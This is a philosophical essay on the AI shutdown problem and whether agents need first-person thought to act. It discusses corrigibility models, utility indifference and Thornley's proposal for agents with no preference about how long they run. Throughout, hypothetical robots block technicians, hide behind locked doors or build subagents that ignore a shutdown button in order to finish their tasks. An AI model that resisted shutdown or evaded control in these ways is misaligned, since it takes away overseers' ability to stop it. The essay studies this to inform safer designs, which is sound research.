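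So far "off" has been a single outcome, with no need to specify which machines it covers. Specifying them becomes harder if an agent can build other agents. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem with a three-step model. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts once more. One utility function scores normal operation. If the programmers press the button, a second function that rewards shutting down replaces it. The modellers specify which final actions count as shutting down.

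Suppose normal work is worth 10. If shutting down after a button press is worth 4, the agent gains by preventing the press, but if it is worth 20, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button. The proofs of the general versions of these results don't depend on what shutting down consists of, and they would still hold if the final action that earned the reward were "stop the conveyor belt". Shutdown also doesn't deprive the agent of later moves, because the model ends after the agent's final action, whatever that action is.

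Soares and colleagues also require that the agent build only subagents and successors that also obey shutdown commands. They note that checking whether the original hardware shuts down isn't enough to ensure this. An agent could switch off its first computer after building a successor that ignores the button, so the score for shutdown must also depend on what the agent built earlier.

They then examine a method that makes the agent indifferent to the button. After a press, the agent receives a correction that brings its expected score up or down to what it would have expected without a press. In their example, an agent starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose that the project is worth 10, and that making the cranes obey the button costs 1. If the programmers press the button, the shutdown score is 0 if the cranes stop and −100 if they don't:

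| The agent's choice | Score without a press | Shutdown score after a press | Correction | Final score after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the cranes obey | 9 | 0 | +9 | 9 |
| Skip this work | 10 | −100 | +110 | 10 |

The agent skips the work. The correction cancels the penalty, however large, so the agent won't give up even the smallest amount of utility to make the cranes obey.

The agent never has to ask whether the cranes are part of it, as a person in its position might. The cranes matter because the programmers' shutdown score includes them, and the programmers could equally have included a rival firm's cranes. *Human Control* (2023) makes a similar decision in its definitions, where one variable records whether the AI system "(and any subagents)" has shut down.

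Soares and colleagues acknowledge that this boundary is hard to draw. An agent on a single computer could save itself to disk and turn off the power. But if an agent is running a building site, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, and dismantling the site safely might require parts of the agent to stay active for days. In their model, the programmers have to resolve this when they write the shutdown score.

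### Counting the agent's own steps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's work comes closest to addressing the agent's continued operation directly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates one of Thornley's theorems about agents that can influence a shutdown button. In English, the theorem says that agents who think they can "do more good while remaining alive" will prevent shutdown. In the formal version, which has no term for being alive, the agent compares what it expects if someone presses the button with what it expects if nobody does, and prevents the press if it prefers the latter.

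Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run. He informally describes trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, as possible "lives" of the agent. Two trajectories have the same length if the agent shuts down after the same number of steps in both. The agent may have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but it must have none between trajectories of different lengths.

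Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and can allow or resist shutdown. Each cell below gives the total number of paperclips, followed by the probability of that length:

| | Runs for one step | Runs for two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |

The expected total is 1.2 for allowing shutdown and 1.8 for resisting it, so an ordinary maximiser resists. Thornley's agent compares the options within each column. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both columns. The agent won't give up that paperclip just to make a longer run more likely, so it allows shutdown. Thornley compares this to a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

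The renaming test mostly works here too. If we sorted trajectories by when a certain lamp burns out, the same reasoning would yield an agent that won't give anything up to change how long the lamp lasts. Thornley notes that other researchers have suggested such conditions could be useful wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within certain contexts but not between them. However, the lamp's failure would have to be added to the states as an extra fact, whereas how long the agent lasts is the number of steps in the trajectory, and each step contains one of its actions. None of the other models has a quantity so closely tied to the agent's own continuation.

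This quantity even shares a feature with "I". If designers train two delivery robots to be neutral about length, the condition concerns robot 7's running time in robot 7 and robot 12's in robot 12. The same rule is about a different robot in each case, much as "I am making a mess" is about a different person for each speaker. But the rule is a condition that the designers impose, and Thornley defines "preference" as a pattern of choice, without reference to the agent's thoughts.

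Robot 7's thoughts could still affect whether the proposal works. Suppose it satisfies Thornley's condition but reads the maintenance schedule without knowing that it is robot 7. It will treat the technician's visit as an event within trajectories it expects to continue, rather than as the end of its own. More coffee is delivered in the trajectories where robot 7 keeps running, so the robot may try to stop the technician even though it has no preference about how long it runs itself.

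## Can an agent act without any first-person thought?

Robot 7 stays in the technician's way because it doesn't know that it is robot 7. This explanation relies on Perry's view that no amount of impersonal belief is enough to lead an agent to act. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject this view and think an agent can act on impersonal beliefs and desires alone. If they are right, a real machine could keep itself running with no more idea of itself than the agents in the shutdown models have.

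They begin by removing the "I" from Perry's supermarket story. In their version, which Ninan discusses, a shopper looks for Clark Kent to tell him he is making a mess, and keeps walking past Superman. When the shopper realises that Superman is Clark Kent, he stops searching and tells Superman to clean up. Like Perry, the shopper changes his behaviour because he learns who someone is, but in his case it is someone else. So Perry's case may be an ordinary case of mistaken identity that happens to involve the thinker. Ninan accepts this criticism and looks elsewhere for a special link between first-person attitudes and action.

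### Why François ducks

In the main example of Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, François is about to be shot and ducks under a table just in time. Here are two explanations of what he does:

| | With first-person attitudes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | François is about to be shot | François is about to be shot |
| Belief | I am François | – |
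| Belief | I am about to be shot | – |
| Desire | That I not be shot | That François not be shot |
| Belief | If I duck under the table, I will not be shot | If François ducks under the table, he will not be shot |
| Action | I duck under the table | François ducks under the table |

Cappelen and Dever's opponents claim that impersonal explanations of action, like the one on the right, are always incomplete because they lack a first-person element. Because this claim covers every possible action, one complete impersonal explanation would refute it. Cappelen and Dever can therefore grant that Perry needed an "I" thought in the supermarket, and choose examples in which nobody is confused about who anyone is.

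In another of their examples, Herman believes that his daughter Nora is in danger and that she will be safe if the door is closed. He doesn't want her to get hurt, so he closes the door. None of these attitudes refers to Herman, even by name. A delivery robot could avoid shutdown in the same way. Suppose it has the goal that coffee reach a certain desk, believes the coffee will arrive if the corridor door is closed, and closes the door. The closed door happens to keep out the technician who was coming to switch the robot off.

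### The action inventory

Suppose that Anais, across the room, has the same impersonal beliefs and desire as François. She runs for help and he ducks, so something other than those attitudes must explain why they act differently.

Cappelen and Dever answer with the action inventory model, in which an agent's impersonal beliefs and desires produce impersonal intentions, such as the intention that François duck. The agent also has an action inventory, the range of actions it can perform. When the agent notices that an intention matches something in the inventory, it acts. Otherwise, the intention "idles". François and Anais may both intend that François duck, but only François has that action in his inventory.

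On this model, contrary to the earlier verdict, robot 7 can act without a first-person thought. Suppose robots 7 and 12 both read the maintenance schedule and both form the intention that robot 7 roll aside. The intention matches an action available to robot 7 but none available to robot 12, so only robot 7 moves. It does so without any thought that it would express as "I am robot 7".

Many readers took the model for a theory of how people act. Cappelen and Dever call their original presentation unfortunate for this reason, and explain that they meant the model as a "proof of concept". If action worked this way, impersonal explanations would be complete, and their argument needs only the possibility that it could. They describe several other possible models. In one, a god carries out people's intentions. A helpful god sends François under the table as soon as François believes that François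 is in danger and wants François not to be in danger. A less helpful god waits until François also believes "I am François".

An engineer faces the same choice when connecting robot 7's plans to its wheels. The plan "robot 7 rolls aside" can drive the motors directly, or the software can first require confirmation that this machine is robot 7. Perry is right about the second design, but an engineer doesn't have to choose it.

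An MDP's action set lists what can be done but not who does it, and is very close to an action inventory. An inventory also works without a belief about who the agent is, because what the agent can do determines which intentions lead to action.

However, the agent in the inventory model still has beliefs, desires and intentions, which an MDP lacks. A reward function resembles a set of desires, but the transition function is not a set of beliefs, because it gives the real probabilities whether or not the agent knows them. Nothing in an MDP corresponds to an idle intention, because a policy chooses only from the available actions and so never selects one that only some other machine could perform. The agent also doesn't have to notice a match, because in an MDP choosing an action is the same as performing it.

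In this respect it is like the demigod Semiramis, another of Cappelen and Dever's examples. She can put a beer on the table just by intending that one be there, but she can't put a biscuit on the sideboard that way. They argue that she needs no first-person beliefs, even about the limits of her powers, since she may intend things at random and sometimes succeed. But Semiramis has intentions, and the claim is that none of them is first-personal. An MDP leaves out attitudes of every kind, so the lack of first-person ones is much less surprising.

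### Robbie the robot

Cappelen and Dever's most useful example for the shutdown argument is a machine with something like a psychology. They build Robbie the Robot in stages:

1. Robbie has basic actions, such as rotating an arm, which hard-coded software triggers by sending current along a wire. The programmers combine these into longer routines such as "lift" and "walk".
2. Cameras, microphones and GPS supply an objective map of the world, with coordinates measured from the centre of the Earth. Robbie is on this map too, as one more object, with the label "R".
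3. To put a book on the table, the program finds the book nearest to R, triggers motions that close the gap between R and the book, and then uses R's arms to move it.
4. Robbie has goals in the form of target maps. When the world is close enough to one of these, Robbie acts to make it match.

R is Robbie's label for itself, but according to Cappelen and Dever there is no sense in which Robbie knows which object it is. Robbie still gets the book onto the table. They challenge anyone who denies that this is action to explain what is missing without assuming the point at issue. They add that Robbie could do without even the label if its arms were fixed in place. It could track only the books and grab whenever one reached certain coordinates, without representing that its arms are there.

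Cappelen and Dever don't discuss shutdown, but Robbie could avoid it if it could also predict how the map will change. Suppose the target map has every book on the table by evening, and a technician is walking towards R to cut its power. Robbie predicts that if the technician reaches R, R will stop moving and the books will stay on the floor. When it searches for motions that lead to the target map, it finds some that first take R behind a locked door. Robbie then avoids shutdown in order to get the books onto the table, as Omohundro's argument predicts, and it does so with a self-label but no de se attitude.

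This works only if the wheels Robbie's program drives are R's wheels. The wiring ensures that they are, so Robbie doesn't have to represent that fact. This is a case of self-location fixed by design. Thinking that Robbie must represent it is an example of what Cappelen and Dever call the overrepresentation fallacy, the mistake of thinking that an agent must represent whatever has to be true for its action to succeed. Their example is a baseball player catching a fly ball, who has to run so that the tangent of the angle at which he sees the ball changes at a constant rate. He can do this without beliefs about tangents, as long as something in his body makes his running sensitive to that rate.

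The charge of overrepresentation defeats a bad argument for first-person representation, but it can't show that a given agent has none. Cappelen and Dever suspect that much ordinary human action is impersonal, but they treat this as a question for research into how brains work.

### Can availability explain who acts?

Ninan's case against the traditional view of belief starts from an example of Perry's. A bear is chasing Al. Al and Betty both realise this, both want the bear to leave, and neither is confused about who is who. Al believes "if I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", so we expect him to roll up. We are relying on a general law that anyone with that belief and that desire will, other things being equal, be motivated to roll up. If we write the belief impersonally, as "if Al rolls up in a ball, the bear will leave", the law fails, because Betty believes this too but has no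 reason to roll up.

Cappelen and Dever can reply that only Al is able to perform the action "Al rolls up". Ninan objects that there is also the more familiar action of rolling up, which Al and the other person can both perform. A difference in what they are able to do therefore can't explain why only Al rolls up.

In response, Cappelen and Dever argue that whether two people "do the same thing" depends on how we classify actions, and that no theory predicts they will do the same thing under every classification. Two people with identical beliefs and desires won't both perform an "action performed by Al", and one may do something dangerous when the other doesn't. Cappelen and Dever claim only that agents with the same beliefs, desires and available actions will act alike when we classify actions by their full content, such as "Al rolls up". They think this regularity is enough for everyday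 explanation.

They add in a footnote that they can get almost the pattern Ninan wants by grouping agents whose attitudes match once we delete the reference to the agent. Al's "if Al rolls up" would then match Betty's "if Betty rolls up" on a day when the bear chases her. This concedes a lot, because what Al and Betty then share looks very much like what they would share if each thought "if I roll up".

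Robbie can still escape despite Ninan's objection. Suppose a second robot, labelled Q, has the same map and the same target. When the technician approaches R, both robots have the same grounds for wanting R behind the locked door, but only Robbie's motors can drive R there directly. To predict which robots in a building will avoid shutdown, and how, an engineer would need to know how each one is wired as well as its map and goals. Ninan doesn't claim that every action requires a de se attitude. He finds the idea "not wholly implausible" but sets it aside because it would not settle what the objects of belief are.

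Stephan Torre raises another objection to the inventory model. In his example, David's trousers catch fire. David stops, drops and rolls, while Susan, standing nearby, runs for the extinguisher. The inventory model explains the difference by the fact that only David can perform the action "David stops, drops and rolls". Torre then supposes that, without Susan's knowledge, her neurons are wirelessly connected to David's motor cortex, so that she can perform this action too. She now has the same impersonal attitudes as David and the same action available, but she still doesn't make him roll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Torre's view as requiring an agent to have a first-person belief that the action is one of its own available actions.

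Cappelen and Dever agree that Susan might not act, but deny that such a belief is necessary for action. An exhausted runner who is convinced that she can't finish an ultramarathon can keep running because she wants to finish, and succeed. Similarly, if David doesn't believe he can stop, drop and roll either, he may still do it while Susan calls for help. A belief about abilities then doesn't explain why they behave differently. Cappelen and Dever suggest that habit does. Babies flail, stumble on some of the things they can do, and get used to doing them, whether or not they form beliefs about their abilities.

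The runner is a good counterexample to the claim that people do only what they believe they can do. The revised case of David and Susan is less convincing. Cappelen and Dever say the two also have exactly the same first-person attitudes, but David still believes his own trousers are on fire and Susan doesn't believe hers are.

For Robbie, Torre's objection matters only for abilities that its program doesn't yet use. Current in the right wire turns Robbie's wheels, whatever it believes about its abilities. But suppose that Robbie's radio could also lock the building's doors, and that nothing in the program connects the plan "the doors lock" to the radio. Robbie then won't lock the technician out, even though that would help with the books. On Torre's view, Robbie would first have to believe that it can lock the doors, whereas on Cappelen and Dever's view, the right training or a line of code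 would be enough.

### Could François deny that he is François?

José Luis Bermúdez tries to prove that impersonal explanations are incomplete, with an argument in three premises:

1. An explanation fails to capture an agent's reasoning if someone could have all the attitudes in it and not act.
2. Someone who has all the attitudes in an impersonal explanation will not act if she believes that she is not the person it refers to.
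3. It is always possible to have those attitudes and believe this.

François, for example, could believe that François is about to be shot, want François not to be shot, and stay in his chair because he thinks he is someone else.

Cappelen and Dever reply that the first premise rules out nearly all explanations of action. Alex picks up a glass because she wants water and believes there is water in it. With the same belief and desire, she would not have picked it up if she had been tied to her chair, or if she had also believed that lifting it would cause the torture of everyone on Earth. We still accept the explanation without adding a belief about torture, because we take it to hold under normal conditions. Not being confused about who one is may be one of those conditions.

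Bermúdez also asks why anyone would collect a raffle prize if it had never occurred to them that they might be the winner. Cappelen and Dever answer that an agent may be designed so that it never considers who it is, just as Alex never considers whether lifting a glass leads to torture. This answer works better for François than for the raffle, because the name or number on a winning ticket isn't already connected to anyone's movements.

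In *Temporal indexicals are essential*, Morgan criticises the other two premises. The claim about denying one's identity assumes that every explanation of an action refers to the agent, but the explanation of Herman's action refers only to Nora and the door. Herman does believe that he isn't Nora, and he is right. Bermúdez could insist that Herman must also form a desire that he himself close the door. But people make a fist without first forming a desire to twitch the muscles in their arms, and Morgan sees no argument that closing a door could not work the same way.

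The remaining premise assumes that for any non-indexical way of thinking about oneself, one could doubt that it refers to oneself. Millikan's active self-names are a possible exception. Morgan writes Millikan's own self-name as "@RM". When a sentence like "@RM runs" appears among her desires, her body starts to run. She would express that desire with "I", but the name isn't indexical, because it doesn't refer to her in virtue of her being the one who uses it. If François has such a name for himself and denies being the person it names, he is thinking something like "I am not me".

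Millikan's idea suggests that Robbie's label is less ordinary than Cappelen and Dever make it sound. The map represents R like any other object, but the program singles R out by measuring distances from it and moving its limbs. Together, they make R work much like an active self-name.

On the inventory model, robot 7 gets out of the technician's way most easily if its schedule and its motor program use the same name for it. If the schedule uses "robot 7" and the motor program uses "R", the robot can read the whole schedule and not act on it. It also needs the belief that R is robot 7, which has the same form as the belief that Superman is Clark Kent. So Perry was right that a premise is missing in this case, but if Millikan is right, the premise need not contain an "I".

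Ofra Magidor's explanation doesn't require a special name for oneself. She attributes the difference between agents to "hard-wired, physiological constraints". Jack runs by lifting Jack's legs, and Jill by lifting Jill's. On this view, two robots like Robbie with identical beliefs can behave differently just because their wires lead to different wheels. Robbie could then avoid shutdown even in the version with no label for itself.

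### Prosser's regress

Prosser (2015) argues in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?* that action requires a particular way of representing one's relations to the things around one. He agrees with the sceptics that indexicality itself is not what matters.

Prosser imagines a creature that lives on a line and eats objects that come within a metre of it. An outsider who wanted to react at the right moment would have to know the positions of both the creature and the object. The creature needs only the distance between them, which it could get by timing an echo. Prosser calls a representation like this first-person redundant, because it concerns a relation between the thinker and an object but doesn't need a separate representation of the thinker. He sees the idea as related to Perry's unarticulated constituents, which are things a thought concerns without any part of it standing for them. For example,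 "the book is to the left" is first-person redundant, unlike "the book is to S's left".

He argues by regress that action needs such representations. Suppose S wants to pick up a book and knows only that the book is to S's left, in the way anyone else could know it. S is then in the same position as an onlooker who wants to make S pick up the book, and so must find a way to act on S. For that, S must know how S is related to S. If this knowledge also represents S as an onlooker would, S needs another piece of knowledge to use it, and so on. The regress stops only when S has a representation that is first-person redundant.

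Robbie seems to be the kind of agent this argument rules out. Its map gives one set of coordinates for the book and another for R, as an onlooker's map would. By Prosser's reasoning, Robbie could know that R has to move left and still need some way of making R move left. Robbie has one, because current in a certain wire turns R's wheels. The regress shows that something has to connect the map to the movement, but not that the connection must be a representation.

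Prosser may not mind this much. He uses an undemanding notion of representation and says the representations his argument requires needn't be conscious or personal. By that standard, the command "turn the wheels left" could count as first-person redundant, since it contains no term for the robot whose wheels turn. Robbie would then meet Prosser's requirement and could avoid shutdown without any thought it would express with "I". Prosser would disagree with Cappelen and Dever only about whether the command represents anything.

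He also limits his claim to a class of actions that people commonly perform, and allows that a god could act just by specifying the outcome. The agent in an MDP is more like that god, because the model leaves out the steps between choosing an action and its effect. The regress therefore doesn't apply to the formal results, but it may apply to a robot built to carry out an optimal policy.

### Is intention first-personal by nature?

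Some critics question whether Robbie does anything intentionally, even if its wheels turn at the right moment. On the harshest version of this criticism, the inventory model can't explain any intentional bodily action, not even François's, because the motivation to act has to identify the agent, and only an indexical belief can do that.

Matthew Babb holds that intention itself is first-personal. On this kind of view, the report that Herman intends those shoelaces to be tied is incomplete, because Herman intends that he see to it that they are tied. Morgan gives a counterexample in which I intend the birds in my garden to have enough food, but hope there are enough worms that I won't have to do anything. If there are, my intention is satisfied even though I haven't seen to it that the birds have food. Even if every intention is about the agent's own actions, its content may just be "to duck",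 which mentions nobody, rather than "that I duck".

Gjelsvik argues in *Indexicals* that doing something intentionally is itself the conclusion of practical reasoning and a form of knowledge. He calls this knowledge "productive" because it consists in making something true. It can fail even when all of the agent's beliefs are correct, as when someone who knows which lift button to press presses the wrong one. Gjelsvik claims that whatever an agent makes true in this way must have first-person content. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, he identifies intentional actions as those that we know about, and whose causes we know, without observation.

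Robbie would probably fail this test, because it finds out what R is doing from cameras and GPS, just as it finds out what the technician is doing. On Gjelsvik's account, Robbie goes behind the locked door but doesn't do so intentionally. Its behaviour still counts as shutdown avoidance, a term that implies nothing about reasons. But we could no longer say that Robbie protects itself for the sake of the books in the way a person might.

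### The case for "now"

Morgan rejects Bermúdez's argument about "I" but thinks a parallel argument about "now" succeeds. Someone who wants to go to a meeting at three o'clock won't go if they don't believe that it is three o'clock now. Herman could close the door without thinking about Herman, but nobody can get to a meeting without going at some particular time, and Morgan can't see how the body could pick that time without "some kind of motor instruction involving 'now'".

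An equivalent of Millikan's names cannot replace "now" either. A mental word that refers to three o'clock at three and to eight o'clock at eight is already an indexical. If there is a new word for every moment, no word lasts long enough for an agent to become disposed to act on it. According to Morgan, "now" differs from "I" because an agent exists at many times and has to choose when to act, but does not exist across many agents and so does not have to choose which one to act through.

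MDPs have the same asymmetry. The soda-can robot needed to know how many hours were left, but not which robot it was. Likewise, Robbie's map has to show the present, or Robbie will still be in the room when the technician arrives.

In *Temporal indexicals are essential*, Morgan leaves open whether "I" is essential too. He later defends the orthodox view in *The essential indexical research program* (2020), arguing that the ways of thinking we associate with "I", "now" and "that" have a role in causing action that no proper name has. If so, the label R can't be what causes Robbie to leave the room. If Robbie's escape is a genuine action, something else in the machine must play the role of "I", even though its builders didn't intend to include it. Cappelen and Dever would ask what that something is. If "first-person belief" just means whatever kind of belief causes action, they agree that Robbie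 has one but consider the claim a tautology.

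## Can a thought concern an agent without representing it?

François's belief that François is about to be shot contains a name for him, and Perry's belief in the supermarket contained an "I", so each has a part that stands for the thinker. Perry (1986), in *Thought Without Representation*, describes how a thought's truth can depend on the thinker even when nothing in the thought stands for them. The shutdown models have no symbol that works like "I", so perhaps they concern the agent in this way.

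### The weather in Z-land

Rain always falls somewhere, so "it is raining" is true or false only given a place, but no word in the sentence names that place. Perry calls the place an unarticulated constituent of the statement.

*Self-Concernment without Self-Reference* (de Sá Pereira, 2016) discusses Perry's example of the Z-landers, who live in complete isolation and have never left Z-land. Unlike most speakers, they couldn't name the place where it is raining if someone asked. When a Z-lander thinks "it is raining", she takes an umbrella, and this works because the rain she sees and the rain that would soak her both fall in Z-land. She doesn't need to think of Z-land as one place among others. Then anthropologists arrive and hand out mobile phones. The Z-landers start talking to people who have different weather, and they now need a word for Z-land because a caller can't tell from "it is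 raining" where the rain is.

The example shows that a thinker can leave a factor unrepresented as long as it stays constant across all the cases she deals with. In another of Perry's examples, people who had no dealings with distant continents could report the time without mentioning a time zone. Price (2012) finds the same condition in Jenann Ismael's book *The Situated Self*, which he reviews in *Abusing One's Position*. Speakers benefit from leaving as much as possible to "architecture", meaning their fixed connections to their surroundings. They need to represent a factor only when it varies, either because they move around or because they meet others who differ from them.

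The thinker can also be a constant of this kind. An animal that sees a pond to the left doesn't need to represent whose left it is, because the animal only ever sees things from its own position.

### What the value of a state leaves out

The value of a state in an MDP also depends on which agent acts, and the notation doesn't show this. Suppose two robots stand in front of the white door from before, with rewards of 0.3 for white, 0.9 for red and 0.5 for blue. Robot 7 has red and blue paint, and robot 12 has only blue. If the modeller lets robot 7 act and keeps robot 12 idle, the value of the starting state is 0.9. If the robots swap roles, the value is 0.5. The scene is the same in both models, and the modeller writes V*(start) for both values.

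The value of a state is therefore its value to whoever acts from that state. The notation has no symbol for "whoever acts from that state", but the phrase is part of what the number means.

There is a good reason to treat the agent as part of the modeller's reading of the model, and not as an unarticulated constituent of the model itself. V*(start) follows from the listed actions, transitions and rewards, and the two models have different lists. Anyone with the right list can work out 0.9 without knowing that the example is about robots, so nothing is missing from the mathematics. The agent becomes relevant when the modeller applies the result to the corridor and claims that the starting position is worth 0.9, which is true for robot 7 and false for robot 12.

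The modeller can leave the agent out because it meets the constancy condition. The same agent acts from beginning to end, so no step of the calculation requires distinguishing it from another. The notation represents things that vary. The soda-can model records the battery level and the hours left, and the off-switch game labels its players R and H because two players make moves. Those labels distinguish one player from the other, just as the word "Z-land" distinguished one place from others once the phones arrived.

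A trained robot could come closer to the Z-landers than the modeller does. Suppose robot 7 has learned estimates of the values of states and compares them when choosing what to do. Its estimate for the starting position is 0.9, and this number affects what the robot does whether or not anyone reads it. If an engineer copies robot 7's memory unchanged into robot 12, the copied estimate is wrong, because robot 12 can't do better than 0.5. Whether the estimate is correct depends on which robot it is in, although no part of it stands for that robot.

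### Two uses of one term

The term "unarticulated constituent" can cover two very different cases. Someone on the phone to a friend in another city may say "it's raining" with her own city in mind. Her thought includes the city, though her sentence doesn't mention it, and her friend understands her by working out which city she means. A Z-lander has no particular place in mind, so a listener has no such thought to work out.

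The modeller who writes V*(start) = 0.9 is like the woman on the phone, because the modeller knows which robot is meant. The robot with the stored estimate is like the Z-lander. Only the Z-lander's case bears on whether a machine could manage without representing itself, because the woman and the modeller both represent the thing they leave unmentioned.

*The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* finds the arguments for such constituents inconclusive. On its account, "it's raining" expresses a proposition that is neutral about location. Hearers look for a place because they are interested in whether they will get wet, carrots will grow or roads will become slippery, which depends on where the rain is. This account suits the modeller's number quite well. The number itself is neutral, and engineers look for an agent because they want to know which machine will paint the door. The account suits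 the stored estimate less well, because a wrong number may lead robot 12 to choose badly even if nobody is interested in what it does.

### Concern without reference

Even if the Z-lander's thought depends on Z-land, it may or may not refer to Z-land. De Sá Pereira finds both views in Perry's paper. In some passages, the weather report as a whole refers to Z-land, although no part of it does. In others, the report merely "concerns" Z-land, so its truth is relative to what happens there, but it isn't about Z-land.

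De Sá Pereira prefers the idea of concern and applies it to animals and infants. He thinks that when an animal sees a predator approaching, the content of its experience may be just "that predator is coming towards", with a gap where a word for the animal would go. Logicians call this a propositional function. It is true or false only relative to something that fills the gap, here the animal having the experience. De Sá Pereira calls this "self-concernment without self-reference". The phrase doesn't refer to caring about oneself, so an animal could have such experiences and be indifferent to its own survival.

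His argument relies on Bermúdez's constraint that we should attribute to a creature only the content that best accounts for its behaviour and reflects its own way of understanding the world. The Z-landers can't tell Z-land from other lands or find it on a map. Even their word "here" would pick out at most some spot inside it. They therefore lack the abilities that would justify saying they refer to Z-land. Similarly, an infant who can't yet distinguish herself from others doesn't refer to herself.

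This changes when the viewpoint varies. De Sá Pereira imagines that the subject's companion has lost her glasses and asks, "Is that a predator coming?" To answer, the subject has to take account of her own viewpoint, because it now differs from her companion's. The question has the same effect as the anthropologists' phones.

De Sá Pereira allows that some animals may represent themselves without language, and he leaves it to empirical research to determine which. But he denies that there is a halfway stage between having no self-representation and having a concept of oneself. If an animal's flight is good evidence that it thinks "a predator is coming towards me", he argues, it is equally good evidence for "I must run" and "I must climb the nearest tree". He concludes that an animal that can combine a representation of itself so freely with other ideas already has a self-concept. This seems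 too quick, because the animal might be able to combine the representation only with the few ideas that matter in a chase.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke defends the halfway stage, partly by asking how a creature combines information about itself. It may register that there is a pond to its left and also that it is running straight ahead, and something has to connect these as facts about one creature. De Sá Pereira replies that if the creature infers the connection, it is using a self-concept, and if the connection happens automatically, below the level of thought, it doesn't require any self-representation. The constancy condition supports him on the automatic case, because if all the information a system receives is about the same body, the system can combine it without checking whose body it is.

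Taylor, in *Selfhood as Self-Representation*, gives self-representation a much larger role. For him, a self is a creature that can use self-representations. Other people can think about Ken Taylor, but only Ken Taylor can do so using Ken Taylor's self-representations. These differ from other representations in what they do, not in what they represent. They connect the thinker's present states with one another and with past and future ones, and they mark the thinker off from other selves. Taylor allows that an artefact could be a self in this sense. He sees no need for unarticulated constituents, because he thinks the mind works with a language-like system of inner symbols.

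Robot 7's stored estimate has none of the functions that Taylor describes, so having it would not make the robot a self. De Sá Pereira could agree, since he also thinks that self-consciousness requires a self-concept. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Taylor is explaining what it takes to be a self, while de Sá Pereira is explaining how an experience can be true or false of a creature that doesn't represent itself. Taylor also suspects that his disagreement with Perry and Ismael over unarticulated constituents may be merely verbal.

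### When a map needs a red dot

For Ismael, whether a system needs to represent itself depends on how it uses information. A frog can catch a fly without a view of its own relation to the fly, if the right causal links connect its image of the fly with the fly. In *Précis of The Situated Self*, Ismael (2011) contrasts this with what she calls self-modelling. A self-modelling system combines information from its senses in one model of the world and treats its own situation as "a free parameter", something that can take different values. It then has to locate itself in the model, much as a traveller uses a red dot to find their position on a map.

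In *The Situated Self*, a review of Ismael's book, Rupert (2007) explains the idea with a map in a shopping mall. The dot marked "you are here" refers to a location partly by being at that location. The printer can add it in advance only because the map will stay on one wall. If someone moves the map to another floor, the dot is wrong, just as robot 7's estimate is wrong in robot 12. A pocket map can't have a printed dot, so its user has to keep track of her own position.

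A dot on a map is also useless to someone who doesn't know how to read it. Price once stood beside a couple who were looking at an airport map. They thought the red dot in the key, next to the words "You are here", marked their location, and concluded that they were off the map.

For Ismael, therefore, something marks one's own position because of how it affects one's movements. In Rupert's reconstruction, a woman wants to leave a room by the door. Her senses give her the position of the door and of another spot in the room, and her mind attaches an inner item, H, to that other spot. H marks where she is if attaching it there makes her body move in the direction that leads from that spot to the door. By this test, Robbie's label R is a red dot, because the program plans Robbie's movements from R's position. But Cappelen and Dever deny that Robbie knows which object it is.

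Rupert doubts the test because it identifies H by whether the woman's movements are rational given her desires, which assumes that those desires already have a definite content. He also thinks that an ordinary representation of the woman at that spot might work just as well. If so, locating oneself on a map might not require a special kind of representation.

A system that locates itself may have no symbol for its location. Ismael points out in a note that the rules for using a red dot can be built into how a system uses its map, so that the system acts in accordance with the rules without representing them. An engineer who finds no dot on a robot's map therefore can't conclude that the robot fails to locate itself until she has also looked at how the map controls its movements.

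In an MDP, the state is a free parameter, and it may include the robot's position if the robot can move. But the agent's identity is not an input to the policy. By Ismael's standard, the model doesn't need a marker for that identity as long as the actions always belong to the same agent.

### Who the thinker is, and when it matters

Cappelen and Dever also describe agents that act without representing themselves in the first person, but they give the agent's identity a different role. François and Anais, who is across the room, can both believe that François is about to be shot, and the belief is true no matter who holds it. François's identity affects only which actions are available to him.

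On Perry's view, whether a thought is true can depend on who has it, even if the thought doesn't represent that person. Suppose François thinks only "about to be shot", with no name and no "I". The thought is true when François has it. If Anais had the same thought at the same moment, it would be false, because nobody is aiming at her.

Robot 7's memory may contain an entry that records that a technician will switch off robot 7 at eleven. If an engineer copies that entry into robot 12, it will still be true. Robot 7 may also have an alarm that signals "technician approaching" without identifying which robot the technician is approaching. If the technician were heading for robot 7, the same signal in robot 12 would be a false alarm. Either the entry or the alarm could get robot 7 out of the technician's way, but only the alarm's truth depends on which robot has it.

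This dependence makes it hard to call the alarm impersonal. Lewis treats all belief as self-ascription, so if the alarm is a belief at all, he would count it as a de se attitude, even though the robot has no symbol for itself. De Sá Pereira would not, because he reserves that term for creatures that can knowingly refer to themselves.

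## What do the models supply that a real agent might have to know?

Robot 7's alarm works because its builders attached the sensor and the wheels to the same chassis. A modeller who describes robot 7 as an MDP relies on facts of the same kind, and writes the model so that they always hold. Five of them matter for shutdown:

| Assumption | Where it enters the mathematics | How it could fail for robot 7 |
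|---|---|---|
| Control | The action set and the transition function: "roll aside" changes this robot's position | Its commands reach another robot's wheels |
| Observation | The policy takes the current state as its input | Its camera picture comes from another corridor |
| Persistence | One policy and one reward function cover all later states | An engineer replaces its program overnight |
| Mortality | The transition function leads to a terminal state | It expects to keep working after the technician's visit |
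| Uniqueness | The transition function takes one action at each step | A copy of its program is acting in the same building |

The robot's success may depend on all five, but some of them may only have to be true, without the robot representing them. Concluding from this dependence that the robot must represent all five would be overrepresentation, in Cappelen and Dever's sense.

### Where the agent ends

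*Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge". Anything the agent can't change at will belongs to the environment, including a robot's motors, joints and sensors, or a person's muscles and skeleton. The agent may still know everything about its environment, in the way that someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

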